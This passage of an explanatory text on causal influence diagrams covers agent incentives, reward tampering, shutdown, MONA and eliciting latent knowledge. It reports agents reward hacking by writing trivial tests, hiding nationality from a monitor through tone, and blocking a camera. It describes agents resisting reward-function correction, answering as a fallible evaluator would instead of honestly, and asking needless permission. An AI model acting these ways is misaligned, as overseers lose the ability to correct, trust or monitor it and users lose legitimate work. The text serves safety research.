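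### A recommender that changes opinions

Suppose a recommender can show a user a polarising post or a neutral one, and its utility is the click rate. A polarising post makes the user emotional with probability 0.6 and a neutral post with probability 0.2. The click rate is 0.3, plus 0.4 if the user is emotional, plus 0.05 if the post is neutral.

| | Polarising post | Neutral post |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.43 |
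| Click rate if opinion were as it is after a neutral post | 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.43 |

The best policy is to show the polarising post. Its click rate would fall from 0.54 to 0.38 if users' opinions were as they are after a neutral post, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. With opinions held fixed in this way, the polarising post's click rate is 0.05 lower than the neutral post's, so the only reason to prefer the polarising post is that it changes users' opinions. That change adds 0.16 to the click rate, which gives the polarising post a total advantage of 0.11.

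In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. Suppose the user was originally emotional with probability 0.2. The system then expects a reward of 0.38 for the polarising post and 0.43 for the neutral one, so it shows the neutral post. In the new graph, the post still affects the user's opinion, but no path leads from there to the reward, so the system has no incentive to control that opinion. It also gets about a fifth fewer actual clicks.

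The system still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, so it still tries to choose posts that suit the user. However, the prediction must be based on the user's original opinion. If the model learned from ordinary records, in which polarising posts had already made many users emotional, it would predict 0.54 for the polarising post and the system would show it again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get without the influence of earlier posts.

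### Side effects and intentions

A system without an instrumental control incentive on opinion may still change opinions. Suppose the polarising post also has a better headline, which adds 0.10 to its click rate whatever the user's opinion. The redesigned system's expected reward is then 0.48 for the polarising post and 0.43 for the neutral one, so it shows the polarising post. This makes 60% of users emotional, although the system gains nothing from their emotions. The test for an instrumental control incentive leaves out such side effects by design.

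Philosophers and lawyers similarly distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car.

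Ward and colleagues define intention in roughly this way. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good were the outcome guaranteed under it. The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and prevent its own shutdown, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed anyway.

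In the original recommender, suppose the neutral post made as many users emotional as the polarising one does. Its click rate would be 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.59, above the polarising post's 0.54. The system that shows the polarising post therefore intends to make users emotional.

The first version of the definition fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough. If she were guaranteed only one of them, keeping the money still wouldn't be as good as giving it away. The refined definition therefore requires a set of outcomes that would be enough together, with no smaller set that would also be enough. This second condition excludes unwanted extras, such as the charity's newsletter.

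Another refinement excludes chance outcomes from what an agent intentionally causes. Suppose a spy signals to submarines, intending to send those that follow the signal into a minefield. If the signal gets lost and a submarine enters the minefield at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the way he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model of the world, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend this death. The diagram has to represent the agent's beliefs to handle such cases.

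Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, but a particular model can have one without the other. Suppose a polarising post raises the click rate by 0.3 because it is entertaining, while the user becoming emotional lowers it by 0.1.

| | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Polarising post | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Neutral post | 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28 |
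| Polarising post, with opinion as after a neutral post | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58 |
| Neutral post, with opinion as after a polarising post | 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

The polarising post is best, even though its effect on opinion lowers the click rate from 0.58 to 0.54. There is an instrumental control incentive because the effect changes the click rate. But because the effect reduces clicks, guaranteeing it would not make the neutral post any more attractive, so the system doesn't intend it. An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending to influence that variable.

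Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) had earlier defined intention by what an agent would do if nodes were deleted from its influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues consider this more refined than their own concept, because it includes only the nodes that determine what an optimal policy does, but they object that it lacks a proper formal definition and may not work for every diagram. A later definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner uses structural causal models. Ward and colleagues show that it lets an agent intend outcomes that it doesn't believe it can influence, which is the same defect that the chess program's intervention incentive had.

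Incentives also differ from intentions because they depend on the decision problem rather than on the agent's actual choice. In another example by Ward and colleagues, a recommender can show videos that match a user's taste or videos that are addictive. The user watches either kind, so both policies are optimal. The response and control tests detect only what all optimal policies have in common, so we can't use them to predict which of the two a trained system will follow.

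### Objections to the tests

The graph can't show how strong an incentive is. If becoming emotional added only 0.04 to the recommender's original click rate instead of 0.4, the polarising post would get 0.324 and the neutral post 0.358, so the system would show the neutral post. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the neutral post would get 0.374 if opinion were as it is after a polarising post. The same graph therefore describes both a system that polarises users and one that doesn't. Everitt and colleagues accept this as a limitation of a method that works without numbers.

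The tests also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which real systems rarely do. Everitt and colleagues (2019) reply that systems come closer to optimal behaviour as they become more capable, so the assumption shows what an agent is striving towards. This reply is more convincing for a recommender that has tried both posts on millions of users than for a system that has never come across a form of manipulation that would increase its reward.

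Another assumption is that the modeller knows the causal graph. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer chooses the system's inputs and objective, and so already knows many of the arrows. If other arrows are uncertain, the tests are simple enough to repeat on several possible graphs. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2019), who argue that any method of inferring incentives needs causal assumptions. But designers don't choose how posts affect opinions, which is the arrow that matters most for the recommender.

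The diagrams don't fit well when the outcome of one variable determines which later variables affect each other. A decision tree can show this more clearly. The tests also apply only to agents that judge their actions by what they cause, as causal decision theory recommends. An agent that treated its choice as evidence about things it can't affect might have different incentives.

The results also depend on which variables the modeller draws. In the redesigned recommender, opinion and predicted clicks are separate nodes, and only predicted clicks leads to the reward. Suppose a modeller merges them into one node, "user response", whose value is an opinion paired with a predicted click rate. The graph then has the path post → user response → reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the merged node. The example has this incentive, because the reward is 0.43 for the neutral post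 and would be 0.38 if the user response were as it is after a polarising post. Although the system is unchanged, the graph no longer shows that the system has no incentive to control opinion.

Leaving out a node can hide an incentive. If the graph of the original recommender shows only post → clicks, it has no node for opinion, and the tests can't detect an incentive to manipulate it. The tests apply only to variables in the graph, so the modeller has to give each variable of concern its own node.

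Representing variables as separate nodes isn't always enough, because variables can act as proxies for one another. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman illustrate this problem with the example of a game company that wants players to buy expensive weapons. Its system matches a new player with a stronger opponent, who uses either a longsword or a flashy, more expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but a player who loses to the mace overrates it and also learns how to use one.

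| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking of the weapons | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace skills | Overrates the mace | Mace |
| Mace (hypothetical) | Mace skills | Unchanged | Never observed |

To remove the incentive to change the ranking, the company rewards the system for the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking. For the mace, the system must predict the last row. If it has learned that players buy the mace because they overrate it, it predicts a longsword and gains nothing by choosing the mace. But the data fit equally well if players buy the mace because they have learned to use it. A system that has learned this second explanation predicts a mace and keeps manipulating players. The two thermometers that always agreed created the same ambiguity.

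More data may include a few examples of the missing case, but these can be misleading. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system might then base its treatment of all players on this one customer.

In a reply to the post, the inventors of the concept agreed that an agent may still influence a variable it has no control incentive for. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make clear that it concerns an agent's subgoals, not its side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because a system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

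Koen Holtman, another researcher who commented on the post, gave an example in which the redesign does help. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but if they do, it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the later ones. Five panda posts get an average of 2 clicks and five cat posts get 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the system predicted clicks from users' original opinions, its estimate for the pandas would be only 0.66, and it would show cats.

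Holtman also noted that if every available post changes opinions, choosing among them cannot prevent the change. And learning from only one post per user, as Carey and colleagues had suggested, would leave the system with much less training data. In their 2021 summary, Everitt and colleagues listed incentives for side effects as a problem for further work, along with Armstrong and Gorman's objections.

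## Removing an incentive by changing the graph

The redesigned recommender lost its incentive to control users' opinions because its designers stopped rewarding it for clicks that depended on those opinions. The same approach works for agents that act repeatedly. Designers can draw a training set-up as a dynamic decision network, look for paths from an action to a reward through something the agent should leave alone, and change the set-up to break those paths.

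In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards. Let aᵢ be its action at step i, sᵢ the state that this action produces, and rᵢ the reward for reaching that state. (Earlier sections gave the new state the number i + 1.) Each state affects the next one, so a three-step network contains the path

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

To apply the single-decision tests to a₁, we treat the later actions as chance nodes that follow fixed rules. A path then runs from a₁ through every later state to a utility node, and each state also leads to its own reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward.

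Designers often want an agent to influence later states. A chess program, for example, has to influence later positions to win. But the same arrows can also make it worthwhile for an agent to disable a sensor now and collect undeserved rewards later. Getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want is called reward hacking.

### Earlier proposals and the arrows they cut

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew graphs of the main proposals for making advanced AI systems safe. They left out the details of training algorithms to compare what each proposal rewards and what the system can influence.

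One of their graphs concerns reward tampering. In the basic network, the reward function never changes, so it needs no node. In reality, a physical computer calculates the reward, and an agent may be able to interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a node θᵢ for the reward function at each step, which creates the path

action → later reward function → later reward

Suppose a robot has three steps and earns 1 point for each room it cleans. It can instead use the first step to rewrite its reward function so that each later step gives 10 points whatever it does. Cleaning three rooms earns 3 points, while rewriting the function earns 0 + 10 + 10 = 20.

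One solution is for the agent to predict each plan's results and score all of them with its current reward function. In the graph, θ₁ now has arrows to all the rewards, and the arrow from θ₂ to r₂ disappears. Rewriting the function and then cleaning two rooms scores only 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points, so the robot cleans without rewriting the function first.

This can leave another path in the graph. If the robot's later actions follow whatever reward function it has by then, the path a₁ → θ₂ → a₂ → s₂ → r₂ remains. A robot that expects to stop cleaning after a change to its reward function has a reason to prevent the change, even if its designers want to correct a mistake.

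Another graph models predictions that come true because people believe them. Suppose a company will collapse with probability 0.1 if nobody reads a system's prediction or if the prediction is favourable, but with probability 0.95 if people read that it will collapse. A system rewarded for accuracy should predict a collapse, because that prediction will be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a favourable one.

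A counterfactual oracle instead gets rewarded for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Predicting a collapse would then be right only 10% of the time, so the system predicts survival. Developers can train it by hiding some of its answers at random and rewarding it only for the hidden ones.

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a more general method called path-specific objectives. The designers choose a variable X that the agent should have no reason to control and a default decision d₀. The agent then maximises

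E[∑ U_{X_d₀}]

This objective is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The real arrow from the decision to X remains, but the objective excludes it. The redesigned recommender works this way, with opinion as X.

| Set-up | Path that creates the incentive | What the designers change |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable reward function | Action → later reward function → later reward | The current function scores every plan |
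| Prediction that people read | Answer → event → reward | The reward depends on the event as it would be if nobody read the answer |
| Path-specific objective | Decision → protected variable → utility | The objective uses the variable's value under a default decision |

These changes are harder to make in a real system than in a diagram. A path-specific objective, for example, requires an estimate of what would have happened under the default decision. The designers must also know in advance which variable to protect.

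### Shutdown

An agent earns no further rewards once people switch it off, so ordinary reinforcement learning can also give it an incentive to disable its off switch. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers five requirements for an agent that people can correct. It must shut down when asked, not prevent shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, pass these properties on to any agents it builds, and otherwise pursue its task. He argues that no single reward function can guarantee all five in every environment where the agent can rewrite its rewards and some catastrophes earn positive rewards.

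Carey and Everitt analysed shutdown with structural causal influence models in 2023. In Nayebi's one-step version of their framework, the agent proposes an action and a person either allows it or orders a shutdown. Three conditions together ensure that the person's expected utility is not negative:

- **Obedience:** the agent always shuts down when ordered.
- **Vigilance:** the person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, the action has lower expected utility than shutting down.
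- **Caution:** shutting down immediately has an expected utility of at least zero.

A vigilant person allows the action only when it is at least as good as shutting down. An obedient agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

For example, suppose an action is worth 10 points with probability 0.7 and −40 with probability 0.3, and shutting down is worth 0. An agent that ignores orders gets an average of −5 points. A vigilant person who can't distinguish the two cases always orders a shutdown and gets 0. One who can distinguish them orders a shutdown only when the action would lose points, and gets an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

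Nayebi objects that this work assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility, which limits its practical use. His agent can obey without knowing what people value because he gives it five separate objectives, with deference to people first and the ordinary task last. He weights them so unequally that no gain on the task can compensate for disobedience.

However, Nayebi himself proves that obedience alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. Citing Carey and Everitt's result, he also assumes vigilance and caution in his guarantee that people benefit. Vigilance still requires people to judge correctly when an action is worse than a shutdown, so his objection applies to that part of his own work too.

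### MONA's two graphs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't require designers to identify every variable an agent might misuse. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The two objectives for action aᵢ are

- ordinary reinforcement learning: E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]
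- MONA: E[rᵢ + approvalᵢ]

The overseer can be a person, a program or a research team, but must judge the action without seeing its later consequences. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer recognises each step as useful.

Both graphs contain the chain of states sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → s_T. In the ordinary graph, the utility nodes for aᵢ are all the rewards from rᵢ to r_T. In the MONA graph, they are only rᵢ and approvalᵢ, each with an arrow from sᵢ. The later rewards are still in the graph, but they are utility nodes only for later actions.

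Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper lists the variables on which action aᵢ has an instrumental control incentive.

| Variable | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Next state, sᵢ | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate reward, rᵢ | Yes | Yes |
| Approval for this action | Not in the graph | Yes |
| Later states, sᵢ₊₁ to s_T | Yes | No |
| Later rewards, rᵢ₊₁ to r_T | Yes | No |

The proof uses the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. In the ordinary graph, for every j from i onwards there is a path

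aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

which passes through sⱼ and ends at the utility node rⱼ. In the MONA graph, the paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → approvalᵢ account for the three incentives that remain. No later state or reward leads to either of the two utility nodes, so none of them can lie on a path from aᵢ to a utility node. (The last line of the printed proof has "j > M", but the argument requires j > i.)

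The "yes" entries are too strong, because the criterion shows only that the graph allows an incentive. If every reward were always 1, an ordinary agent would have no incentive to control anything. The "no" entries, which are the ones that matter for safety, hold in every model with the MONA graph.

### How good the approval has to be

MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal policy if approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy. In that case, rᵢ + approvalᵢ is the Q value from the section on Markov decision processes, so the action with the highest immediate score is the best action.

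They also prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Take the manager who makes decisions in weeks 1 and 2 and still earns points for health in week 3. Suppose the overseer would never send anyone to the doctor, but can accurately predict how this would turn out. For an employee who is ill in week 1, the scores are

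- visit: −4 + 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 30 = 122
- no visit: 0.3 × 190 + 0.7 × 30 = 78

A program that imitated the overseer would earn 78 points on average. A MONA agent would send the employee. If it also sent him in week 2 when he was still ill, it would earn 132.4 points, the best possible result.

In practice, overseers can't predict future rewards this accurately. The experiments test what happens with less reliable approval.

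### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues designed three tasks in which an agent can cheat by combining two or more steps. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The two methods differed in whether rewards from later steps could influence the training of earlier ones.

In the first task, the agent, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code's score was the fraction of these tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The agent could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

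The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and evaluated them on another 500. Gemini could already solve such problems, so they told it that it was a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. This code passed all ten tests and scored another 0.016 points because it was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list. The MONA agent sorted the list. Overall, the ordinary agents scored higher on the measured reward but lower on separate, high-quality tests.

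In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the data so that the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that used it could average 1.

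MONA agents reached about 0.4 points, a limit that ordinary agents exceeded, although the monitor almost never penalised either. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. This intervention on one node greatly lowered the ordinary agents' reward but did not affect the MONA agents'. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, when a Welsh applicant became English, the summary described the same finances more negatively.

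The experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused the agents to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through its tone. The researchers suggest that the language model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third task was a simple game on a grid, usually four squares by four. The agent earned 1 point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box entering the hole. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing in both.

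For example, if the honest solution took 5 steps and the trick took 15, the honest solution would earn 0.95 points and the trick 1.85. The overseer based its approval on a policy that pushed in only one box. An honest move that left this policy 4 steps from the goal would get an approval of 0.96, while a move towards blocking the camera that left it 6 steps away would get 0.94, so a MONA agent would choose the honest move.

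Farquhar and colleagues also varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. MONA agents, which optimised one step ahead, didn't block the camera, while agents with long enough horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed longer horizons to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for agents to do the task well but too short for them to cheat. Agents given no approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

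A fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA gives up and leaves in place

MONA agents can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first impression would have given the move low approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because MONA also excludes harmful strategies that people don't understand. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still limited.

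The arrow from the next state to approval leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough to judge individually.

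The way the overseer forms an opinion matters too. In a version of the loan task, the researchers showed the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the language model and used the reward for that model's decision as approval. This adds the path

summary → fixed model's decision → approval

The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, even though it optimised only one step ahead. Judging an action by its actual consequences restores the arrows that MONA is meant to remove.

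An agent may cheat by accident even with a correct graph and perfect optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues use an example to show that looking further ahead doesn't always increase the total reward. The following rewards would reproduce that example.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Second path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and happens to get 91 points. An agent that looks two steps ahead prefers the second path, because over two steps it is worth 9 points and the first path is worth −9. Similarly, a short-sighted agent may take the first step of a reward hack because that step is attractive in itself, and could then be in a position to complete the hack.

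A trained system also may not be optimal, and it may cheat out of habit from earlier training even if MONA gives it no reason to. In one version of the camera game, the agent always blocked the camera at the start. MONA training taught it to stop, but the agent was a small network and the game was simple.

### When the evaluator can't see the truth

Many systems no longer receive rewards after training. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram with utility nodes can still predict such a system's behaviour if the system acts as though it were maximising its training reward. The graph of the training set-up doesn't guarantee that it will, because a system can learn a different goal that leads to the same behaviour during training.

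In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for systems that answer questions. They want a training method that makes a capable system report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check.

The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine (Y) affects three measurements, such as temperature and rainfall. The system receives a question and the measurements before giving an answer (D), so the question and measurement nodes have arrows into D. The system doesn't observe Y directly but may be able to infer it from the measurements.

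The developers also see only the measurements. They can base rewards only on variables they observe, so only those variables can have arrows into the utility node. If sunshine is latent for them, the graph can't have an arrow from Y to the reward.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the actual value of Y, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman may honestly give a wrong decision.

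They prove that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine Y. The result covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node in which the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment and the answer affects only the reward. The second condition excludes self-fulfilling predictions. They also assume that the system's model has the same variables as the real environment and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes.

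In this setting, rewarding true answers seems a good way to teach honesty, but it requires someone or something to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues represent this evaluator by a node E, and the system earns 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.

If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can predict, honesty doesn't maximise the reward. Suppose a system checks code and a human engineer evaluates its answers. For a certain kind of code, the system is 95% sure there is a fault but knows there is an 80% chance that the engineer will approve the code. The answer "correct" then earns 0.8 points on average, while the honest answer, "faulty", earns only 0.2. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions as before, every robustly capable system, meaning one that chooses an optimal policy for each version of its environment, will answer as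 the evaluator would.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's opinion | Honest system | System that imitates the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good code, during training | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious fault, during training | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle fault, after training | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

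The proof compares a utility function that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies in all the training environments. A system that maximises agreement everywhere is therefore also optimal for truth during training, but it gives the wrong answer about the subtle fault. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that are optimal during training, it may produce the one that maximises agreement.

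The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, not that it will fail or that no method can succeed. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the method doesn't favour either system. Real training algorithms may favour one, for example because it is simpler to represent, and the theorem doesn't predict which. A method that also examined the system's internal workings might distinguish the two, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this.

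The theorem shows a limit of changing the graph. Developers can add an arrow from the truth to the evaluator during training by using only questions they can check, but that arrow will be missing for the harder questions they want to ask later.

### Diagrams as prompts

Causal influence diagrams can also be part of a system's instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to draw a diagram of its task before it acts. The model uses functions from the PyCID library to add nodes for outside factors, its choices and its objectives, and to connect them with arrows. Another function checks for errors such as loops and disconnected parts.

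A program then converts the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the model's prompt. Before each action, the model identifies the node for its current stage and considers how to act more safely and helpfully. It can revise the diagram as it gets more information. For a coding task, the diagram might show that running a script affects both helpfulness and safety, and that safety also depends on whether the script leaks data.

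Hahm and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks. MobileSafetyBench involves controlling a simulated phone. They used 35 harmless and 35 risky tasks from it to measure helpfulness and safety. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases in which a model might run harmful code. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks, such as creating ransomware, and 176 harmless ones.

The table gives the results for RedCode-Exec. The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the model refused, and the second is the percentage in which the harmful code achieved its purpose. The safety prompt told the model to look for risks but didn't ask for a diagram.

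| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Diagram prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 / 70 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 73 | 26 / 46 | 48 / 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 / 64 | 42 / 43 | 51 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 / 73 | 22 / 60 | 35 / 52 |

The diagram prompt gave the best results for all four models, but 34% to 52% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. Hahm and colleagues report that GPT-4o's refusals rose by 54% on the risky phone tasks and by 13% on AgentHarm compared with existing safety prompts.

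They also claim that the method had no noticeable side effects on harmless phone tasks. But their detailed results include a drop of up to 14% in completed tasks for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly because the models asked for permission before reading text messages. Asking may be reasonable on a real phone, but it is still a drawback if the user has just told the model to find something in a message.

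These experiments test a prompt rather than the theorems about incentives, because the method doesn't change what the models' training rewarded or apply the path criterion to their diagrams. Comparisons with prompts that ask for no diagram also don't separate the effect of the arrows from the effect of describing the risks in more detail. The function that checks a diagram can find a loop, but it can't verify that an arrow represents a real cause.

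## Recovering the diagram from data and from behaviour

Modellers usually rely on knowledge of how a system works to draw the arrows in its diagram. Without that knowledge, they have to infer the diagram from records, experiments or an agent's behaviour. Even when the arrows are known, records of past actions give the right probability tables only if the recorded frequencies match the effects of those actions.

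### When records show the effects of actions

An online learner tries actions itself and records the results, while an offline learner has only records of what another agent did. Schulte and Poupart argue that confounding is a problem only for offline learners, and only when the other agent could see something the learner can't.

They call two policies observation-equivalent if both choose actions from the same observations. One is the behaviour policy, which generated the records, and the other is the policy that the learner builds from them. Three common settings meet this condition:

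- **Online learning:** the agent may sometimes act at random in order to explore, but it still has the same observations.
- **Complete observability:** AlphaGo first learned from games between human masters. The whole board is visible in Go, so the masters had no hidden information about the position.
- **On-policy learning:** the learner evaluates the same policy that generated the records.

An agent's action can depend only on its observations, the beliefs it has formed from earlier ones, and random noise. A learner with the same observations and beliefs therefore knows every parent of the action except the noise, which affects nothing else. Schulte and Poupart use the result that conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening on it when all its parents are known.

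To prove this, let a be the action, y the outcome, x the values of the known variables, and u the values of all the others. Let pa be the values of the action's parents, all of which are included in x. An intervention removes the factor P(a | pa) from the product formula, so

P(u, y, x, a) = P(u, y, x | do(a)) · P(a | pa)

Conditioning on x and a means summing over u and dividing by the total for all outcomes y′:

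P(y | x, a) = [∑_u P(u, y, x | do(a)) · P(a | pa)] / [∑_{u,y′} P(u, y′, x | do(a)) · P(a | pa)]

Because x fixes the parents, P(a | pa) is the same number in every term and cancels. What remains is P(y | x, do(a)).

The cancellation requires P(a | pa) to be greater than zero. If the behaviour policy never took an action in some situation, the records contain no data on that action's effects there.

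### The injured player

Schulte and Poupart's football example shows what happens when the learner is missing a parent variable. As before, only healthy players shoot, and a shot goes in exactly when the player is healthy and the goalkeeper unfit. Suppose there are 800 attacks close to the goal. The player is healthy in 400 of them, and the goalkeeper is unfit in half of the attacks by healthy players and half of those by unhealthy players.

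| Player | Attacks | Recorded shots | Recorded goals | Goals if the coach had ordered a shot every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Injured | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

A coach whose records leave out health sees a success rate of 200/400, or 1/2, but ordering a shot in every attack would give only 200/800, or 1/4.

If the coach adds health to the records, the estimate for healthy players is correct. But injured players never shot, so the coach still can't tell from the records how often they would score. A player learning during play could find out by occasionally shooting while injured.

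The error also affects long-term plans. Suppose the coach considers a rule of shooting half the time, whatever the player's health. If the player doesn't shoot, the team keeps its position with probability 1/2 and gets another chance. With a success rate of q per shot, the value V of being close to the goal satisfies

V = ½q + ¼V

Schulte and Poupart find that the recorded rate of 1/2 gives V = 1/3, whereas the correct rate of 1/4 gives V = 1/6. The coach would expect twice as many goals as the rule would produce.

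A hidden cause is harmless if it affects only the action. If injured players were just as good at scoring but still chose not to shoot, the success rate would be 1/2 by either calculation. Observation-equivalence is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

People aren't always aware of what influences their choices. Bareinboim gives the example of a gambler whose bets depend on how drunk he is. The gambler should treat his wish to make a risky bet as a reason to reconsider it. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program's interface determines its inputs, so the causes of its actions are unlikely to be hidden from it. This is convincing only if the learner has access to all those inputs. If a car's policy used full camera images but its engineers saved only short summaries, a program that learned from the summaries would lack some of the information that influenced the car's actions.

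### Why hindsight needs more

Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of question about an action the agent didn't take. A what-if question takes account of what the agent did, and a hindsight question also takes account of how things turned out.

Suppose the coach sees that a player close to the goal didn't shoot. The player must be injured, so the probability that a shot would have scored is 0, which differs from both the recorded rate of 1/2 and the interventional rate of 1/4. But if the coach already knew all the causes of the player's choice, the choice itself would provide no further information, and the coach could answer this what-if question with ordinary conditional probabilities.

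Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes the ball, and his team scores at the next step. A hindsight question is whether an immediate shot would have scored. It certainly would have, because the goal shows that the goalkeeper is unfit. Before the goal, the probability that a shot would score was only 1/2. The calculation first updates the beliefs about hidden variables using everything that happened, then replaces the action and predicts the new outcome from the updated beliefs.

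Even an online learner can't generally answer hindsight questions from frequencies alone. As with the sprinkler and the lawn, two models can produce the same frequencies under every policy but differ on whether, when a pass failed, a shot would have scored instead. The learner therefore needs the functions of a structural causal model as well as its probability tables.

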